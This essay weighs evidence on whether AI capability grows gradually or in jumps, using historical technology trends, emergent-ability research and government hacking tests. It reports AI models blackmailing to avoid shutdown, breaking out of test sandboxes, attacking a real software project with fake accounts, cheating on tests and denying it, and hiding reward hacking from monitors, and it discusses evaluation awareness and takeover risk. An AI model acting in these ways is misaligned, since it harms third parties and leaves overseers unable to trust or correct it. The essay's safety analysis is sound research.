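The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, because messages from New York to London had until then gone by ship and taken over a week. But this figure is for a short message, and the cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons also look less abrupt when measured by cost, since they weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same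 blast.

Some sudden jumps came from steady progress. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, but early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet. Speed and range both improved over the next sixteen years. In 1919, the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic nonstop was about four times faster than the best liner, and the speed record for crossing the ocean jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Anyone who had plotted the range of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump. Grace thinks the same was true of intercontinental missiles in 1957.

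### What the base rate says about AI

Each trend had, on average, about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or 1% per decade. AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped by more than ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend.

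This is a reason to doubt that AI will, by default, make a jump worth a century of progress. It is much weaker evidence against the smaller jumps that could undermine a safety plan, because AI improves so fast that ten years of progress is a very high threshold. If an ability doubles every 4.7 months, as one recent estimate for hacking suggests, ten years of progress is about 25 doublings, or a gain of almost 50 million times. A jump worth two years would be a 34-fold gain, which the study wouldn't have counted but which could leave a developer with a model far more capable than any its safeguards had been used on.

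The frequency of jumps also depended on what was measured. The 16 trends that tracked features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. If AI follows the same pattern, a single skill is more likely to jump than general capability. Google DeepMind's plan allows for jumps in single skills, but one skill could be enough to cause great harm if it is hacking or designing pathogens.

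The estimated size of a jump also depends on the curve used to extend past growth. The Victorian steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been speeding up, as the records of British warships suggest. AI that speeds up its own development could likewise seem to jump while following an accelerating curve.

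Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes of pace. Fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one change coincided with a jump. The record for the warmest superconductor rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material broke it in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace cautions that this pattern needs checking, but if it holds, people who have just seen a jump in AI should expect fast progress to continue.

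### The evolution of human intelligence

Yudkowsky's main example of a capability jump is human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only six or seven million years ago, yet humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees still use simple tools such as sticks for catching termites. In his interpretation, a modest change to the brain greatly expanded what humans could do, and a modest change to an AI might have a similar effect.

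The fossil and archaeological records also support a more gradual account. Brains grew over more than two million years. People with modern anatomy have existed for about 300,000 years, but they took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, and their brains had hardly changed in the meantime. The technology came from knowledge accumulated over many generations. In a 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but much better on tests of learning from others.

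A small improvement in learning from others could have had a huge effect on accumulated knowledge without any sudden change in the brain. Over 500 generations, a stock of knowledge that shrinks by 1% per generation falls to less than 1% of its original size, while one that grows by 1% per generation becomes 145 times as large.

If the decisive step in human evolution was a better brain, AI might take a similar step whenever someone finds a better design. If it was the ability to build on what others know, language models have already had much of the benefit, because they learn from what people wrote down. They could still cross a threshold of their own if they became able to add reliably to that knowledge without people, which Byrnes thinks they can't do. Human evolution is a single case, nobody measured intelligence while it was happening, and, as Christiano objected, evolution wasn't selecting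 for scientific ability. The case shows that a very large change is possible, but it should have little effect on estimates of how likely one is in AI.

### Emergent abilities and how to score them

In 2022 many researchers thought language models' capabilities were already jumping. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly ever add three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose sharply once the model had about 13 billion weights.

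Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of language tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit, it improved smoothly.

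Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and has the same independent chance of getting each digit right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average digits right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A researcher who counted correct digits would see steady progress, but one who counted only complete answers would see almost none until the model was getting seven digits right, and then a rapid rise.

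Later work found that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task to see how close they were to learning it. In some cases, this let them predict an ability that would appear only in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

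Developers can therefore sometimes predict an ability, but not very far ahead. Gradual gains in partial-credit scores are also only partly reassuring. Someone who needs a ten-digit account number can't use one with only nine correct digits, so for that person the sudden rise in complete answers is real.

### A change of slope

On broader measures, AI progress has sped up without an obvious break. METR reported in 2025 that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. The time horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the first rate and about sevenfold at the second.

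Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as it had in the two years before. The speedup began a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which was trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. AI was doing little AI research at that point, so the speedup more likely came from a new training method than from recursive self-improvement.

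The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has seen a similar change in hacking. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend.

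These measures might miss a moderate jump. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it estimated a time horizon of 14.5 hours, but the uncertainty range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because the test had too few long tasks. That range covers four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the recent rate, so a model a year ahead of the trend could have produced the same result as one exactly on it.

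AISI found that letting models use more computing power during tests changes both how hard a task they can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving. If newer models make better use of extra computing power, tests that allow little of it will understate their progress.

### The network that GPT-6 Astra broke into

One result from late 2026 looks much more abrupt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to attack a simulated company network without human help. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in earlier tests of this kind, but it left none in Zero Energy and gave the network stronger defences. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

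Sol was a strong baseline, with the best result on an older AISI network, The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. An attack on that network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had also expected Zero Energy to last as a test. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, saying that the models "blew through" its tests at the first attempt. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do on its networks before.

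But steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in scores on a pass-or-fail test, as it did with the ten-digit answers. The Last Ones is another example. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of its 32 steps and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. The average rose by less than half, yet Opus never finished the attack, while Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

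Small numbers of runs also exaggerate the contrast between "never" and "always". A model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all of twelve runs, and one that succeeds 22% of the time has the same chance of failing in all twelve. If an attack took 32 equally hard steps, a model would go from 22% to 78% by cutting its failure rate at each step about sixfold, from 4.6% to 0.8%, which is still a large improvement.

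The time each attack took is more informative than the pass rate. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. If AISI had stopped every run after 20 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed at least half the time. Part of the apparent jump would then have come between those two models. AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the jump might have come earlier with a longer limit.

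Tests of varying difficulty show what changed between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, a company that tests how well AI can hack, reports these success rates in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The first four rows are for challenges that involve finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
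| Hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Most of these rates doubled and one more than quadrupled, but none went from failure to near certainty. The difficulty labels deserve little weight, because Irregular assigns them by predicting difficulty before each run, and Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. The previous step had been small. In its earlier assessment of Sol, Irregular found that GPT-5.5 had already discovered the most serious weaknesses that Sol did.

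The most likely explanation is that hacking ability rose unusually fast between the two models and that the scoring exaggerated the rise. Part of the gap may not reflect progress over time, since OpenAI now sells Sol as a cheaper line than Astra. Nobody can measure the jump the way AI Impacts would. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI can't say how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier networks, so there is no trend line to compare the result with.

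### What a crossed threshold means for defenders

Before an attack, it matters whether AI ability jumps or grows steadily past the level of a company's defences. Defenders can prepare for steady growth if someone is tracking the right measure and knows roughly where that level is. On the day of the attack, how AI passed that level makes no difference to a company with a network like Zero Energy.

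AISI was tracking hacking ability closely and still expected the network to withstand attacks for longer. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. If the length of hacking tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, it more than doubles in the time needed to build such a test. Testers may keep finding that a model has passed the threshold before they have a test for it.

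OpenAI had a little more warning. Its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", applies to a model that can either find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that early test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out this rating, and it increased its testing of safeguards. OpenAI therefore noticed the change in time to act before release, but outside defenders depended on it to do so.

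In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, written with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues for letting defences develop alongside weak models. He expects that if many people first have access to weak AI models that can hack, companies will learn to stop them and strengthen their defences as the models improve. Restrictions that keep all such models out of reach could fail suddenly, and defenders would have had no practice. Cotra doubts that Narayanan's approach is safe if AI improves mainly inside companies, where the public sees little of it until it is already powerful.

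Attacks in 2026 partly followed Narayanan's pattern. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been fixing weaknesses at a record rate since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Stopping such attacks gives a company useful practice, but does little to prepare it for an AI that does original research to find its way in.

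Defenders may have only months to catch up. AISI found that two recent open models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would arrive in the first half of 2027. But AISI warned that its comparison can't predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urges all organisations to reconsider their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the practical advice as exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours.

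These results don't show that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into any company. AISI switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. Nobody monitored the network or responded to the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most real ones and had no users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI still regards the result as a minimum estimate of what these models can do.

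### AI's growing share of AI research

Hacking ability could rise abruptly without AI accelerating its own development. The best recent evidence on whether such acceleration is happening comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 23% of the research tasks they were given in March and 46% in October, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

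Even a doubling in seven months could have only a modest effect on the pace of research. If a researcher's work consisted entirely of such tasks, and each success saved all the time the person would have spent on the task, researchers would have worked 1.3 times as fast in March as they would without AI, and 1.85 times as fast in October. If checking the agents' work took 15% of the time each task used to take, those figures would fall to 1.09 and 1.45.

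The success rate was also much higher for monitoring training runs (79%) than for writing the code that serves models to users (25%). Research speeds up less than the average success rate suggests if people have to wait for the tasks that agents do badly. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, which could bias the figures either way. They may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the success rate will understate the improvement. They may also learn which tasks suit the agents and stop handing over the rest, which would make the success rate overstate the improvement.

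These figures measure how much work AI can contribute, but an intelligence explosion also depends on what that work achieves. OpenAI's agents could double their contribution every year without speeding up progress if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, or if experiments had to wait for chips. The agents also need chips to run, and the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

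The case for doubting recursive self-improvement is still weaker after the October figure than it was in March. AI now does a substantial part of the work at a company that builds it, and two measurements seven months apart can't show whether its contribution is levelling off or accelerating.

Cotra had asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if evidence from inside AI companies showed that they were letting AI work at the level of a team leader, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. An agent that fails at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks is well short of that level.

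## Laboratory and deployment evidence on finding and fixing faults

Gradual growth in AI capability lowers the risk only if faults show up before they cause serious harm, people notice them quickly, and fixes still work in more capable models. In 2026, AI companies and government testers published evidence on all three conditions, much of it about incidents in their own tests.

### Faults that appeared before serious harm

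In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. The model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of the 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

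The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Mythos 5 submitted such code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm. Whether it succeeded depended partly on a decision by someone not involved in the test.

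Anthropic found similar incidents in its own records. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the model's attacks can be excused by a belief that its surroundings were simulated. The researchers rebuilt AISI's exercise as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 through it again. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. When Anthropic edited the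 record of one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

The problem therefore lay in the model as well as the test setups, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models had the chance to cheat on hacking tasks in a separate set of AISI tests. All five did, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, so asking a model what it did is a poor way to find its faults.

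So far, serious faults have appeared in systems that could do only limited damage. This fits Shlegeris's hope that developers will see dangerous behaviour in AI too weak to get away with it. Anthropic says that in its four incidents Claude kept to its assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, never worked with other agents and never tried to hide what it had done. The incidents are weaker evidence about motives, because the models were trying to finish a task people had set and showed no sign of plotting for themselves.

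### How long detection took

People noticed some of these faults much later than others.

| Incident | When it happened | When people found or reported it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's supply-chain attack in AISI's test | July 2026 | Found in July, reported on 4 August | Weeks at most |
| A false tip to a police website by Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2026 | Reported in the autumn | About two months |
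| A break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Found in August | About seven months |

The false tip was among the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Haiku 4.5 had submitted its tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police system had marked the tip as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

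The January break-in took longer to find because Anthropic missed it in its first search. The company had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each run, and reported three incidents in July. It had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR and found the fourth incident among them.

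Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is good evidence that such break-ins were rare. It is much weaker evidence about faults that leave no trace of internet access, and Claude might share some blind spots with the models it reviewed because they belong to the same family.

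At METR's recent doubling time of a little over four months, the tasks a model can complete become about three times as long in seven months. Anthropic also released stronger models in that time, including Claude Fable 5. A correction round can't begin until someone notices the fault. If noticing always took seven months, a three-year takeoff would allow about five rounds, even if every repair were instant.

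Repairs went faster once people knew about the problem. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most testing by about 1 October, eight weeks after its public report. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier it built to detect a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

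These changes make it harder for a misbehaving model to do damage, but they don't change its behaviour. They would also have to keep working as models improved. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Repairs in later models

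The clearest example of repairing a model's own behaviour concerns blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. The Jerusalem Post reported that the model resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios. In one run it read in the company's emails that someone planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Other developers' models behaved similarly.

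Anthropic came to believe that the cause was internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company now considers the behaviour completely gone from its newer models. If so, this was a full round of correction, in which researchers found a fault in the laboratory, traced its cause and removed it from later, more capable models. Anthropic's explanation also supports Byrnes's view that language models get many of their motives from human writing, which would make their faults easier to trace than those of a brain-like system.

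There are two reasons for caution. First, news outlets around the world described the blackmail test, so newer models may have been trained on the coverage and may recognise the test. Second, Anthropic has since published other cases, in which a model alters records, hides a change to code, mislabels a transcript or coaches a person to act on its behalf. A mislabelled transcript could go unnoticed for months, unlike a blackmail threat, which the recipient would notice at once.

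Anthropic's figures show that its latest models are much less likely than Mythos 5 to reach outside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Researchers deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often each model used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

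The misbehaviour fell by 92% between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, and the rate stayed low in Mythos 5.2, a more capable model than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model improved in coding, reasoning and vision, and solved two open problems in black hole physics. People who put their hopes in gradual growth predicted this kind of result, in which misbehaviour stays low as capability increases.

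The next drop was much smaller, only about a sixteenth between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and could easily be chance. The last few per cent may be harder to remove, or Anthropic may have spent its effort elsewhere. Either way, the test caught these faults, while pessimists worry most about faults that no correction round can reveal, which the 3.1% would not include.

The rates are lower still in ordinary use. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, an intermediate model, and reported that certain actions of concern occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions. These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception. However, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach.

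Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they more often detect that they are being tested.

### Tests that models recognise

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their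 answers* (2026).

A model can suspect a test without acting any differently. Anthropic therefore looked for signs that the suspicion had affected what its models did. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that scored this high:

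| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, these figures don't measure whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model may take more care if it thinks someone is grading its honesty, and less if it thinks the people around it are simulated. Mythos 5 apparently took less care for that reason when it attacked a real software project.

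Suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1% of all scenarios, but never when it suspects a test. Its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is then 3.1% divided by the share of scenarios in which it doesn't suspect one.

| Scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

The last row is a worst case that combines figures from different tests by different organisations. If suspicion makes a model more reckless instead, its rate when it does not suspect a test would be below 3.1%. A low score therefore means little on its own once a model suspects nearly every test. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.2's more frequent suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

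Developers can make tests more realistic, which gets harder as models become better at noticing small inconsistencies, or they can train models to act the same whether or not they suspect a test, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles. To check whether that training had worked, researchers would have to vary how real a situation seems while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did a small experiment of this kind with its edited transcript. The result was worrying because Mythos 5 misbehaved in both versions, but that consistency was reassuring about the value of tests.

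### A penalty that hid the fault

Evaluation awareness can hide a fault that no one has tried to repair. Training can also hide faults, and Google has described a case of this. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) recount a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

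*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheating probably rose by about a quarter, but an overseer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it had fallen by three-fifths. If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

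The penalty was very likely the cause. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. But this was a single small run, unconnected to any model that Google released, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

MIRI had warned that training could drive bad thoughts "underground", and something similar happened here by accident. Anthropic's bumpers are partly a response to this problem.

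Google's own solution is to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and it cites the accident as an example of why. Any developer could easily adopt this rule, but the accident also shows that a company can break it without meaning to. Here, researchers could still examine the solutions to find shortcuts that the model hadn't mentioned in its reasoning. That check would be much less useful for work so advanced that people couldn't tell a shortcut from a good solution.

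Gemini 4 Argon, the model Google did release, didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

### Experiments on how misalignment spreads

Incidents show that a fault exists but rarely how it arose, so researchers study causes by deliberately creating faults and comparing the results with a control. Two experiments from 2025 examined whether bad behaviour learned in one narrow area spreads to others.

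Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. In a control, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples also learned to write insecure code, but didn't show the wider misbehaviour.

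The difference suggests that the model had learned something about what sort of assistant would write such code. A teacher's helper and a saboteur can write identical programs, but they would answer other questions differently. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers almost only when it saw that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

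Anthropic's experiment, published that November as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used programming tasks from Claude's actual training. Researchers had a model read documents describing ways to cheat on them, then trained it on tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, though no one had trained or told it to do so. When the researchers asked it to help write a program that detects cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

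The researchers then tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training, in which the model learns from ratings of its answers in conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations, which resembled the training, but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversations would have missed this misbehavior.

Safety training on a wider variety of situations worked much better. So did telling the model, during the original training, that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90% even though the model still cheated almost all the time. This matches the result for the security class, where permission also kept a narrow habit from leading to wider misalignment.

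Researchers set up both experiments to produce misalignment, so the percentages don't indicate how often it arises in normal training, but the results do help in judging whether faults can be corrected. Spreading makes a fault more dangerous but also easier to notice, since a model that misbehaves in many areas gives testers more chances to catch it. The worrying case came after safety training in Anthropic's experiment, when the misbehaviour had disappeared only from the place where people were most likely to look.

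### From today's models to systems able to take over

None of these models could have taken over, and Mythos 5 attacked openly and left a complete record. Their behaviour is therefore limited evidence about a system that could take over and is waiting for a chance to do so.

This record still gives optimists a lot of support. People found every serious fault described here while they could still fix it. Blackmail went from common to absent in Anthropic's tests, use of credentials and files from outside a sandbox fell more than tenfold in a few months, and researchers found easy ways to keep cheating from spreading. If systems able to take over develop from these models in small steps, and developers keep finding faults at this rate, most of the faults could be gone by the time such systems exist.

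Pessimists would point out that developers remove the faults they can see, so the remaining ones are increasingly those that their tests miss. Meanwhile, models recognise more of the tests and depend less on writing their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI estimated that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, a mathematics problem that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model AISI had tested.

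The fall in visible faults does little to settle this dispute, because both sides would have predicted it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 10% or 90% of catastrophic faults are hidden. They give a fall like the one in Anthropic's tests a 90% chance if few faults are hidden and a 70% chance if most are, since developers would fix the visible ones in either case. Seeing the fall should then raise their confidence that few are hidden only from 50% to 56%.

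Anthropic's risk assessment is more cautious than its test scores might suggest. After the summer's incidents, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and it gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, but only "somewhat likely" that people would prevent a catastrophe if they did. Its case for safety therefore depends more on the fault being absent than on people being able to contain it.

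The report supports "very unlikely" with four weaker arguments. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's alignment assessment each make such a fault "unlikely". The details of Anthropic's training, and its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, each make it "somewhat unlikely". Four modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could weaken at least two of these at once. Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations, along with the chance that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly as they get larger.

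Deliberately misaligned models, like those that could test Anthropic's bumpers, would provide better evidence. If one team trains hidden faults into models and another team looks for them, researchers can measure how many faults an audit misses, which they can't do by counting naturally occurring faults. If the second team found 19 out of 20 planted faults, in models that recognised most of their tests, pessimists would have a good reason to lower their risk estimates, at least for the kinds of fault that researchers know how to plant.

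## Surveys and forecasting studies of why estimates differ

Better audits would narrow the disagreement about AI risk only if people's estimates depend on how many faults stay hidden. Several research teams have tried to find out what the estimates depend on. Assumptions about AGI architecture, capability jumps and chances to correct mistakes all appear in their results, as does a more general difference in what people accept as evidence.

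### A tournament and its sequel

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other to change its estimates much.

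The superforecasters and experts disagreed less about the near future. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did. This is a small reason to trust the experts more on the speed of progress, but it is only weak evidence about which group is right on extinction.

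Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never engaged with the arguments for AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) by bringing together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Participants read, made forecasts, argued online and held about 35 moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. An article on the project appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

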